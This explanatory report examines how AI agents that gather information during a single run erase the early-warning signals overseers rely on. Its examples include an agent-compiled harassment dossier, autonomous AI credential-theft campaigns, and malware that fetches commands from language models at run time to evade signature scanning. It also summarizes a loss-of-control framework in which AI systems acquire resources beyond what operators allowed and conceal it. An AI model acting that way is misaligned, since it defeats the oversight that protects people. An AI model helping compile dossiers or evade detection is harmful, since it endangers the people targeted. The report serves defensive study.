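# Early-Warning Signals and AI Agents That Gather Information Only at Execution Time

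## What precursor signals are and how overseers use them

A precursor signal is an observable event that tends to come before a harmful act and can prompt someone to look or intervene. Police, chemical suppliers, network defenders and AI companies all rely on such events to prevent harm. For example, a person planning to break into a company's computer network might spend three weeks renting a server, saving software and manuals to a laptop and running dozens of searches about the company. The server firm takes a payment, security software on the laptop scans the saved files, and the search company receives the queries, so several parties have a chance to notice. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, a browser or a code interpreter. Given the same goal, it can do the equivalent lookups in one run, meaning one continuous execution from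 instruction to final action, which may last twenty minutes. Execution-time acquisition means obtaining information, code or access during the run that uses it, instead of beforehand. In this example, it removes most of the three weeks in which somebody might have noticed the plan.

A precursor signal's lead time is the time between the signal and the harm it precedes. In the example, the server rental has a lead time of about three weeks, which is enough for a report, a phone call and a visit. The person's last search has a lead time of perhaps an hour, which is enough for little more than an automatic block.

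Signals can also mislead. A false alarm is a signal that prompts someone to look when no harm was coming, and a missed case is a harm that occurs without a signal having prompted anyone to look. Because very few people plan serious harm, even a good signal produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten buyers in a million have a harmful plan, and that some odd behaviour shows up in nine of those ten and in one percent of everybody else. Watching for that behaviour yields nine true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is a real case, and the tenth buyer is still missed. A stricter test would cut the false alarms but probably miss more buyers. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes the same trade-off in network security.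 This trade-off is the main reason most schemes treat a signal as grounds for a closer look and not as proof.

### Four kinds of signal

Purchases are the most familiar kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that someone could also misuse to make a bomb. It defines a suspicious transaction as one that gives reasonable grounds, after weighing all relevant factors, for suspecting that the buyer intends such misuse. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if the customer only attempted it, to a national contact point that operates day and night. The regulation lists five behaviours that deserve particular attention:

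- The customer seems unclear about the intended use.
- The customer seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot plausibly explain it.
- The quantities, combinations or concentrations are uncommon for legitimate use.
- The customer will not prove identity, address or professional status.
- The customer insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

Most of these are things a shop assistant notices in conversation, so the regulation requires sellers to instruct their sales staff. For a more tightly restricted group of chemicals, members of the public need a licence (where a country grants licences at all), and the seller checks it along with proof of identity. A professional buyer must state an intended use, which the seller compares with the buyer's trade. The European Commission promised a proposal to revise the regulation in 2026 in its internal security strategy,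 *ProtectEU* (2025), and described the review as under way in its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026.

Software can detect warning signs in downloads and stored files without needing a conversation to examine. Network defenders look for indicators of compromise, which are observable traces of attackers or their tools. One common type is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies the file. An investigator who finds a malicious file after one attack computes its hash and shares it. Firewalls and security software elsewhere then compute the hash of each file they handle, and block the download or stop the file from running if the hash is on the shared list. The organisation that owns the network sees the alert, and its security supplier often does too.

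The lists vary widely in length. Paine and colleagues report that one open exchange, AlienVault, held about 5.5 million hashes of a single type in January 2023. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and industry partners investigated APT33, a group the industry regards as state-sponsored, they circulated nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. Even a small firm without a security team can use such a list. Because a hash matches one exact file, it hardly ever flags an innocent one, but it also gives no warning of a file that nobody has yet examined. Hashes can also identify material other than malware. The European Commission's agenda has Europol, the EU's police agency, building a shared database of hashes so that hosting companies can recognise known terrorist material.

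Queries come even earlier, because people tend to ask before they act. An AI provider is the company that serves a model, and it receives every prompt users send to that model. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run automated classifiers on these prompts, and their staff can review and close flagged accounts. But the provider rarely knows the circumstances behind a request. A question about how a break-in works may come from a student, a novelist or someone responsible for preventing break-ins, so a single query is weaker evidence than an odd purchase.

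Unlike ordinary purchases, orders for regulated goods or services are examined for their content by a specialist supplier. The clearest case is synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. To screen an order, the company checks who the customer is and compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, describes a US policy of November 5, 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

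A framework of April 2024 had already made screened purchasing a condition of federal life-science funding, but an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The framework required suppliers to attest that they complied, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, notes that only Congress could extend the duty beyond federally funded science. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European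 Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US market-access rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would.

### What these schemes take for granted

All four kinds of signal depend on an early step that leaves a record, someone who sees that step and can judge it, and a way to tie it to a person.

The requirement that a signal come early is the easiest to overlook, because signals involving physical goods nearly always do. European Union lawmakers wrote in the regulation's preamble that a homemade explosive might be made and used only a significant time after the sale. That delay makes a 24-hour reporting limit reasonable, but the limit would be useless against a harm that normally followed within an hour. Hash-matching can work with much shorter lead times because software compares and blocks the files, though a file still has to pass a checkpoint before it runs.

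Records matter because a signal may mean nothing until later. European sellers must keep the details of restricted sales for 18 months. An *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for DNA suppliers to store orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat back to its source, even where no single sequence would have looked worrying by itself. Many of the largest suppliers already do so voluntarily. In network security, a defender who learns of a new indicator can search last year's logs for it, unless they have already been deleted under a retention policy. Paine and colleagues add that defenders must be able to extract the trace from the technology that produced it and connect it with later activity. This condition matters a great deal for agents, because a trace inside an exchange that nobody can read cannot serve as a signal.

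Some recipients are better able to judge a signal than others. A chemical seller knows what a normal order looks like, and a DNA supplier has software and biologists to assess orders. A web host that serves one page to one visitor has no comparable knowledge or resources, so it cannot tell whether the visit is suspicious. Even for professionals, an indicator of compromise has little value without context, such as which attacker it relates to and when someone last saw it in use, because they cannot decide whether to log it, watch it or block it.

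The identity checks tie the event to a person, which is the condition that intrudes most on privacy. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that processing customers' data and passing it on interferes with the right to private life, and it rules out any general duty on marketplaces to monitor. This is also the one condition of the four that a scheme can sometimes do without. A firewall can block a file by its hash even though the hash doesn't identify the sender and attributing an attack to a particular group can take intensive analysis. Losing the link to a person therefore does more damage to schemes that end in an investigation than to schemes that end in a block.

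### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have a general method for choosing signals in advance, called indications and warning. It took shape in the United States after the Second World War, when analysts wanted to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and equipment build-ups. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, explains the method and applies it to AI systems that slip out of their operators' control.

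The method distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a development that analysts expect to see if the threat is approaching, and an indication is evidence that the development is occurring. Analysts first define the threat, then list its indicators and gather information about them. They agree beforehand which indications will trigger which response. These terms overlap awkwardly with the vocabulary of computer security, where a hash on a watch list corresponds to an indicator in the intelligence sense and a match on a particular machine corresponds to an indication.

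The report proposes seven indicators for loss of control. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which an AI system seeks tools, networks, permissions or outside help beyond what its operators allowed. Its expected signs are unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and anomalous calls to other software. The report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 means indicators have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means there have been isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that converge on the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

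Misuse by people is a different threat, but overseers can prepare in the same way, by deciding what to watch for, finding out who can see it, and settling the response before the signal arrives. The scale is harder to apply because it tracks incidents that accumulate across laboratories and products, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. A single agent run can begin and end while the warning level stays the same. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, observing that growing autonomy makes human supervision reactive, so an organisation may lose meaningful control before it recognises the warning signs.

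### How an agent works, and who is around it

An agent is a model plus ordinary software that connects the model to tools. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to check whether the firm's accounting software has a known security flaw and, if so, to install the fix.

1. The software passes the instruction to the model, together with a description of the tools available.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to outside software. Here it names the search tool and supplies the words to search for.
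3. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text.
4. The model takes in the instruction, its own earlier steps and the new result, and produces the next tool call, perhaps to open the vendor's security notice and then to check which version the firm has installed.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or takes a final action, in this case installing the update.

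The office manager never named the vendor's notice and could not have listed the lookups beforehand, because each one depended on the result of the previous one. The agent also did not need to save the notice as a file. The text went into the model's working context, which is the material the software gives the model at each step, and the model used it there.

A run does not normally change the model's parameters, so the model does not retain what it retrieved. The working context disappears unless somebody saves it. A run can still leave behind its effect on the outside world (here, an updated program), any files the agent wrote, the tool operators' records of the requests they answered, and an agent log. An agent log is the record of a run, such as its prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources, results and approvals. Whether a log exists, and who holds it, depends on how the parties around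 the agent have set things up.

| Party | Role in the run | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction | The instruction, the final result and whatever progress the agent displays |
| Deployer | Builds the agent on a provider's model and chooses its tools and permissions | The whole sequence, if it keeps a log |
| AI provider | Serves the model | Each prompt, including the tool results inside it, and each output, at least while processing them |
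| Tool operator | Runs the search engine, website or database that answers a tool call | The requests it receives, usually without the instruction behind them |

One company may fill several of these roles. When a person uses an agent sold by the AI provider, the provider is also the deployer, and nearly everything passes through that one firm. In the office example, the provider and deployer are more likely to be separate. The search engine's operator receives a few words about an accounting package, perhaps from the deployer's servers, and can't tell whether the user is a worried office manager or someone who hopes the fix is missing. The provider can see the instruction but may not know who the deployer's customer is.

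Agents are already common enough for these divisions to matter. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the agents that people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Some agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. For these agents, the table's AI provider row applies only if an outside company hosts the model, and the deployer may be the only party that ever holds the full sequence. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain rather than depend on model developers.

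## Why signals disappear when an agent gathers resources during its run

A search for information about a private individual shows how warning signals disappear, because almost every step is ordinary until somebody uses the result. Suppose a man wants to harass Dana, a former classmate with no public role. He wants to find out where she works, roughly where she lives and how she spends her weekends, then post it all online so that strangers will bother her. The facts are already public but scattered across a staff page, a running club's results, a school newsletter and a friend's photographs.

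### One dossier, compiled twice

The job takes him two weeks of evenings by hand. He starts with a search engine, then buys a report from a people-search site, a business that sells compiled public records. He asks a mutual friend where Dana moved, and the friend finds the question odd. He keeps going back to a few social media profiles and copies what he finds into a folder. On day 14 he posts the dossier.

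With an agent, he types one instruction. The agent searches, opens pages, compares their contents and returns a finished summary after 40 minutes. He posts it 20 minutes later. For simplicity, the AI provider in this example also sells the agent, so one firm both serves the model and runs the software around it.

| Party | What it sees when he works by hand | What it sees when he uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
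| Search company | Repeated searches for one name from one person's account, from day 1 | A burst of queries from the agent firm's servers, within minutes |
| People-search site | A payment from a named customer, day 3 | Nothing, if free pages are enough |
| Mutual friend | An odd question, day 6 | Nothing |
| Social network | One account returning to the same few profiles, days 7 to 12 | A few page requests from a data centre, or nothing |
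| Running club's web host | One visit from a home connection, day 8 | One visit from a data centre, minute 12 |
| Anyone who uses or examines his laptop | A browsing history and a growing folder, from day 1 | The instruction and the finished summary, minute 40 |
| Agent firm | Nothing | The instruction, every search and every page the agent reads, from minute 0 |
| Dana | Perhaps a call from the friend, day 6 | The post itself, minute 60 |

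Most of the parties in the middle column would not have understood what they were seeing during the manual search, and many harassers who work this way probably meet no obstacle. Still, half a dozen parties had some chance to notice over two weeks. When an agent does the search, only one firm has a good view of it, and that firm has an hour to act.

Forty minutes is an invented figure, but researchers have measured shorter times. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent to audit how much a curious stranger could learn about people. Starting from little more than a name and an affiliation, it compiled each profile in under ten minutes for less than three dollars, and over 90 percent of the facts were correct. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, set a harder task by stripping the direct identifiers from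 the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and asking a web-searching agent who each person was. The agent named 226 of them correctly, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each profile cost between one and four dollars.

Those forum users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who take care to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues compare the minutes the agent needs with the hours a dedicated investigator might need. The example takes two weeks because it assumes an amateur who spreads such hours over his evenings. Spreading the work out, more than the total effort, gives other people time to notice.

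### Lead time shrinks to the length of a run

The friend in the manual version could have warned Dana eight days before the post. In the agent version, the earliest sign comes 60 minutes before the post, and only the agent firm receives it.

Lead time is measured to the harm, though, not to the end of the run. If the harasser waited a week to post the summary, a flag from the run would still come a week early. The agent reliably removes only the time he would have spent gathering information. How much warning remains depends on how soon he acts, and if the agent itself takes the harmful action, there may be no warning time beyond the run.

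Cyberattacks increasingly fit that last description. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a September 8 report by the company's threat intelligence group, describes a financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a multi-agent system there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, one simple prompt and written instructions for the agents, and went from planning to completing a campaign of credential theft in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to accounts) belonging to third parties. Riley's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents dealt with technical problems as they arose, with no operator involved.

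A security team that reviewed alerts each morning could have missed the whole six-hour campaign between two reviews. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, expects criminals to move towards "attacks that are faster than we can respond to."

The case is weaker evidence about execution-time acquisition because the agents followed preconfigured playbooks. Someone had done part of the preparation before the six hours began, and that work could have left signals. One campaign also can't show how long people would have taken to do the same job. It does show that planning, building and acting, which used to be separate stages with gaps between them, can now all happen within six hours.

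### The user may never store the material

A harasser who works by hand keeps a folder because he cannot remember two weeks of findings. A partner might open it, or police might find it while examining the laptop for another reason. An agent does not need the folder because it holds the pages in its temporary working context. The harasser gets one summary instead of dozens of documents, and that summary does not exist until the end of the run.

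This matters more when the material is itself a warning sign. Network defenders share lists of file hashes, which security software compares with the files on a user's machine. Text that reaches a model in a distant data centre never becomes a file on that machine, so the software has nothing to compare with the list. The agent firm could make such a comparison on its own servers, but it would be separate from the check on the user's machine.

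British lawmakers dealt with a version of this problem before agents were common. Section 58 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2000* originally made it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing such information. Offences like this let police intervene before an attack, based on what a person has gathered. But they suited a time when people who wanted to use a document generally kept a copy. The wording was much harder to apply to someone who read the document on a website and saved nothing.

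Parliament amended the section with effect from April 12, 2019. It now also covers a person who "views, or otherwise accesses, by means of the internet" a document containing such information. The amendment made explicit that downloading counts as making a record, and it raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. A reasonable excuse is still a defence. The amended *Terrorism Act 2000* gives three non-exhaustive examples, which are work as a journalist, academic research, and not knowing or having reason to believe that the document contained such information.

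The amendment moved the legal threshold from keeping material to viewing it, but it gave nobody a new way to detect the viewing, so police still need someone's record of the visit. With a hosted agent, the firm that runs it may hold that record instead of the suspect's internet provider. The amendment's phrase "otherwise accesses" seems broad enough to include a person who sends an agent to fetch a document. However, a user who saw only the agent's summary might argue that they never knew what it had opened, and the section does not make clear how far that argument would succeed.

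### Traces scatter, and each one looks ordinary

The organisations that publish facts about Dana do not consider them sensitive. Chen and colleagues describe publishers such as universities, employers and community groups, which post names and achievements to promote themselves or keep an archive. Chen and colleagues sort what a stranger can learn into three tiers. Some facts, such as an email address, turn up in a direct search. Others are implied by a text, as when a remark about a commute reveals a city. The deepest tier consists of patterns that no single source contains and that an agent works out by combining sources.

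That last property is a serious obstacle to early warning. The running club's web host holds race results, not the conclusion that Dana is away from home every Sunday morning. It therefore has no reason to guard the page and no way to recognise the visit that supplies the last fact needed to reach that conclusion.

The manual search was also scattered across many of the same sites, but two of the parties to it could see repetition. The search company had two weeks of queries about one name from one account, and the social network saw the same visitor return to the same profiles. Two others, the friend and the people-search site, dealt with the man directly. The agent bypasses those direct dealings and compresses the repetition into a brief burst among many other customers' requests.

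Each request in that burst also resembles ordinary research. Recruiters look up candidates, relatives trace one another, and journalists verify sources' identities. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a researcher identified six scientists from partly redacted interviews through a series of tasks that each seemed benign on its own. A tool operator that sees only one of those tasks can reasonably let the request through, because it doesn't see the instruction that would reveal the request's purpose.

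### Requests come from a cloud service

When the harasser opens the club's results from home, the web host records an internet address that his provider can usually match to a customer if police ask. When a hosted agent fetches the same page from a data centre, the host records a cloud company's address, which many other users' agents may share. Only the agent firm can then link the request to a person, and only if it kept the records. Agents that work through the user's own browser are an exception, because their requests still come from the user's connection.

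The six-hour theft was a worse case. As Riley notes, its traffic came from the victim organisation's own cloud addresses, so it looked legitimate to its recipients. Anyone who traced a request would have reached the victim.

A web host can still refuse a suspicious request without knowing who sent it. But the harasser can then try elsewhere, whereas a police visit might have stopped the harassment.

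### A simple model of the loss

The separate losses are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. For each signal, let v be the chance that someone sees it, r the chance that whoever sees it recognises what it means, and q the chance that the response then beats the harm. A signal stops the harm only if all three happen, so its chance of doing so is v × r × q. If the signals are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

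P(stop) = 1 − Π(1 − v·r·q)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the signals. The product is the chance that every signal fails.

The payment, the odd question and the repeated profile visits are three signals from the manual search. In this example with invented numbers, each has a v of 0.5, an r of 0.2 and a q of 1, since all of them come days before the post. Each signal then has a 10 percent chance of stopping the harm and a 90 percent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so P(stop) is 27.1 percent.

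Suppose the same three signals all appear within a 40-minute run, and a flagged case waits two days for a human reviewer. If the harm follows at once, q is 0 for every signal. Because v and r are multiplied by q, P(stop) is also 0, however good the reviewer's judgement is. If the reviewer is replaced with one automated check that reads every step during the run and can halt it, v is 1 and q is back at 1. With r still at 0.2, P(stop) is 20 percent, which is most of what the three signals offered in the slower case.

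Real signals are rarely independent. A harasser who behaves oddly towards one party is likely to behave oddly towards others, so the signals tend to succeed or fail together. If the three manual signals always succeeded or failed together, P(stop) would be 10 percent instead of 27.1. The same applies to checks inside a run. Three independent checks with an r of 0.2 would stop 48.8 percent of cases, but three copies of one classifier reading the same text would miss the same cases and stop only 20 percent. The formula also omits an effect that could raise P(stop): if the friend and the social network shared information, each might recognise something that neither would have recognised alone.

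The model also leaves out false alarms. A check can reach a higher r by flagging more runs, but most of the extra flagged runs will belong to recruiters and relatives.

It also does not count attempts. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change they measured to lower cost and not necessarily to greater skill, because a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their agent used. Cheaper searches probably lead to more attempts. Suppose 100 people would try to compile such a dossier by hand and about 73 would succeed. If agents raise the number of attempts to 300, an in-run check that stops 20 percent of them lets 240 succeed. To hold successes at 73, the check would have to stop about 76 percent. The effort of searching by hand therefore exposed some people and discouraged others, and an in-run check directly replaces only the exposure.

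### Does a hosted agent leave a richer record?

There is a good case that this account is too pessimistic, and that agents have replaced a handful of weak clues with something close to a written plan. A harasser searching manually never had to tell anyone what he wanted, but he does have to tell an agent. The agent firm then holds his instruction, each query, each page and the finished dossier in one place and in order. No search company, friend or web host ever had a comparable record.

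The objection is right about v, which rises to 1 if a check reads every run. It is plausible about r too, because an instruction to find out everything about a named private person is a much stronger warning sign than a visit to a page of race results. The single in-run check needs an r of only 0.271 to match the three manual signals, and at an r of 0.5 it would stop half of all cases.

In practice, r is hard to estimate. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave their agent profiles of 33 scientists drawn from interview transcripts. It identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and in the other 22 cases it either refused or offered no name. Because those 22 cases aren't broken down further, we can't tell how often the model recognised a privacy problem. It refused at most two thirds of the time, and 11 searches of a kind many people would object to ended with a name. Even when the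 agent does refuse, nobody is warned unless the system reports the refusal.

The objection is weakest on timing. Riley reports that in September Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. By mid-November it had, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). No human took part at any stage, and the tools favored speed over stealth, so they left obvious forensic traces. Investigators had Russian-language comments in the code, a configuration file with instructions for its user, and victim data, stored on a server, that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. But the victim data was there because the attackers had already taken it, and even with this much evidence the researchers did not name a group or a state.

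Brad LaPorte makes a related point about company networks in SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams*. He argues that by the time an alert sounds, an agent has already begun to act. LaPorte is marketing chief at a firm that sells software to block harmful code before it runs, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the article also cites Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, which found that the time attackers took to move deeper into a network after first entering it had fallen from hours to as little as 22 seconds, too short for a person to review even a complete log.

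A late record still has some value. If the harasser has a list of several people, the run about Dana could lead to a closed account or a police visit before he reaches the next name. The record would then be evidence in Dana's case and a precursor signal, with useful lead time, for the others on the list. This depends on someone connecting the post to the run while the run's record still exists. The record may be missing if the AI provider has agreed to zero data retention, a contract term under which it does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request.

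The objection also applies only to hosted agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had broken into. No AI provider receives the group's prompts, so no provider has the detailed record on which the objection depends. ITPro reports a separate case from April in which an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to run powerful processors at the victim's expense. The owner of such an account may instead see an unexplained bill or a sudden rise in computing load, but neither shows what the model is doing.

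### Gone, moved or too late

"Lost signal" is a loose phrase, because it covers three situations that call for different repairs.

Some signals no longer exist. The friend receives no odd question because nobody needs to ask one, and the people-search site receives no payment. Better logs or faster reviewers cannot recover these signals because there is no event to record. They also cannot restore the provider's view of prompts when an attacker runs the model on machines the provider does not control. Overseers can only look for a substitute, such as the cloud owner's unexpected bill, and ask whether it comes early enough to be useful.

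Other signals still exist but have moved to the agent firm. The firm now holds most of the harasser's search history, along with an instruction that makes it easier to understand. It also holds the identity behind a visit to the running club's page. Recovering these signals depends on whether the firm keeps them, who may examine them and whether anyone else can ask for them, none of which requires detecting anything new. The signals can also be lost through an ordinary business decision, if the firm deletes the records or agrees never to keep them.

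The remaining signals reach a party able to judge them, but too late. Examples include a flag that waits two days for review and much of the forensic evidence from November's automated attack. More data won't help with these signals. An automatic halt might help by shortening the response time, and a forced pause before the agent's final action might help by lengthening the lead time.

The same event can belong to different groups for different parties. The agent's visit to the club's page is useless to the web host, which cannot tell what it means. For the police it is a moved signal, because they must now go to the agent firm for a name. For the firm, the visit comes at minute 12, which is 48 minutes early if software is reading and two days late if a person is.

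## Malware that generates its code while running

Malware, software written to steal, spy or destroy, is the best-documented real case of execution-time acquisition. Security firms collect the copies it often leaves on victims' machines, analyze them and publish their findings, whereas a harasser's search seldom leaves anything an outside researcher could study. Since 2025, these firms have reported copies that contain a request to a language model in place of the program instructions analysts would have expected.

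### Why a stored file gives warning

Most malware arrives on a computer as a file, and scanners check the file without running it, which security engineers call static detection. Besides hashes, scanners use signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from earlier malware. A signature can be looser than a hash. For example, it can be a sequence of instructions that every version of a program shares, so one signature may catch many variants.

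Signatures also create more work for attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the older pattern, in which espionage groups used a custom toolkit until defenders had built signatures for it, and then had to start developing again.

### When the instructions come from a model

Conventional malware that copies a company's documents contains the commands for finding and copying them, so a scanner can match those commands in the file. The newer kind contains a plain-language request and the means to send it to a model, which returns the commands as text after the program starts. The commands do not exist yet when the scanner reads the file. The model may also word them differently on the next machine, so a signature taken from one victim's commands may not match another's.

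Attackers have long written malware that downloads its later instructions from a server they control, and defenders respond by blocking that server. A firm cannot so easily block an AI provider that its own staff use all day. *LLM Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte, 2025) reports that the malware's network traffic looks identical to legitimate use, and that static signatures fail because the malicious logic appears only at run time. Delamotte works at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

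Defenders can still use behavioural detection software, which watches what a program does as it runs. A program that suddenly copies hundreds of documents looks suspicious wherever its commands came from. But this warning comes while the program is running, so the harm may already have begun.

### Google's findings from November 2025 to May 2026

Google's threat intelligence group documented the change in issues of its tracker published before the one that described the six-hour credential theft. In November 2025, Google listed five malware families with AI features, including three it had observed in real operations and two it classed as experimental.

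| Family | Role of AI | Code or commands generated at run time? | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Carried text aimed at AI-based security tools | No | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Requested new versions of its own code from Gemini, Google's model | Yes, in testing | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Requested scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files | Yes | Experimental |
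| PROMPTSTEAL | Requested commands for collecting system information and documents | Yes | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Used AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for secrets | Not clearly | Observed in operations |

Only PROMPTSTEAL clearly combined real use with run-time generation. Google identified it in June 2025, when APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program sent requests to an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, ran the commands it got back, and sent the results to the attackers. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* attributes the program to APT28 with moderate confidence. It places PROMPTSTEAL at level 3 of its maturity scale and PROMPTFLUX at level 1 ("experimenting").

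PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had disabled the function that would have replaced its code, and Google judged that the program could not compromise a device or network in that state. Google described the technique as nascent but expected to see more of it.

The next example was HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026 from samples it had first observed the previous September. HONESTCUE sends a request to Gemini, receives source code and runs that code in memory. The code then fetches and starts another program. HONESTCUE never saves the generated code as a file, so a file scanner can't inspect it.

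Google, which operates Gemini, is not much better able to detect the malware than the scanner on the victim's machine. Google thought that HONESTCUE's request was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who did not know what had sent it. The scanner can examine the program but has no access to the code Gemini will generate for it, and Google has that code without the program. Either might recognise the danger if it could examine both.

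A single submitter uploaded many slightly different samples of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files against many antivirus products. Google inferred that one person or a small group was testing the program, probably at the proof-of-concept stage. Such testing comes before an attack, so it can give useful early warning, although security researchers also upload variants of suspicious programs for innocent reasons.

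Google reported in February that it had found no experimental AI technique that transformed the threat landscape, and no state-backed group with a breakthrough capability.

In May 2026 Google analysed PROMPTSPY, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to an Android phone. The Slovak security company ESET had identified it first. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, which PROMPTSPY performs before sending the next description. This cycle makes PROMPTSPY an agent, whereas PROMPTSTEAL used requests that its developers had written in advance. Because the goal is separate from the main prompt, Google believes the developers meant PROMPTSPY to handle several kinds of task. An analyst who reads only the main prompt cannot tell which task comes next.

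By then Google was describing a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI in attacks, though it still called the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". Such caveats go out of date quickly. The fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers came to light only six months later.

### How much of this malware reaches victims

A large collection of samples can make the danger seem greater than it is. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them on customers' computers, and the company's existing products raised alerts on all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or conventional malware with AI branding. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware executes, so existing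 behavioural detection still works.

That is good evidence about AI-written malware, but weak evidence about programs that call a model as they run. Unit 42's criteria were broad enough to include conventional malware with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL and three months before Google saw HONESTCUE. The samples on those computers included a fake recipe application and ransomware that an AI model had probably helped to write. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as getting its instructions from a model. A study like this can also include only samples that somebody has already found.

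In March 2026, Unit 42 examined two programs that call a model. The first stole browser data and made four kinds of request to an OpenAI model. None of the requests helped with the theft, and Unit 42 thought defenders would probably notice the extra activity. The second asked a model whether conditions on a machine were safe enough to continue an infection. Malware developers usually write the rules for that decision into the program, where analysts can read them and learn what the attacker fears. Asking a model instead removes that clue, but the program then installs a well-known tool that defenders can recognise by other means.

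### What model access gives away

A program that depends on a hosted model has to carry or obtain an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account making a request. It also needs a prompt and has to contact the model's provider. Conventional malware needs none of these, so each is a potential new signal.

The provider can also intervene by closing the account behind a program's key, which immediately ends model access for every copy that shares the key. A new file signature, by contrast, has to reach every machine it is meant to protect. Closing the account is less effective against programs that depend less on the model. PROMPTSTEAL relied on a model for its commands, but the data-stealing program that Unit 42 examined had default values for some failed requests and could have kept stealing without the model.

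Attackers sometimes reveal more to a provider than they intend. In November 2025 Google described an Iranian state-sponsored group that had asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. The disclosure was unusually useful because it came while the group was developing its tools, not running them against a victim.

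Outside researchers can also look for these signals if they have copies of the files. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, report that SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal samples for the distinctive formats of AI providers' keys. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 unique keys. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, reports that most were innocent leaks. Developers of ordinary software sometimes leave a key in a program by mistake, and a search for keys cannot distinguish these from keys that attackers include deliberately.

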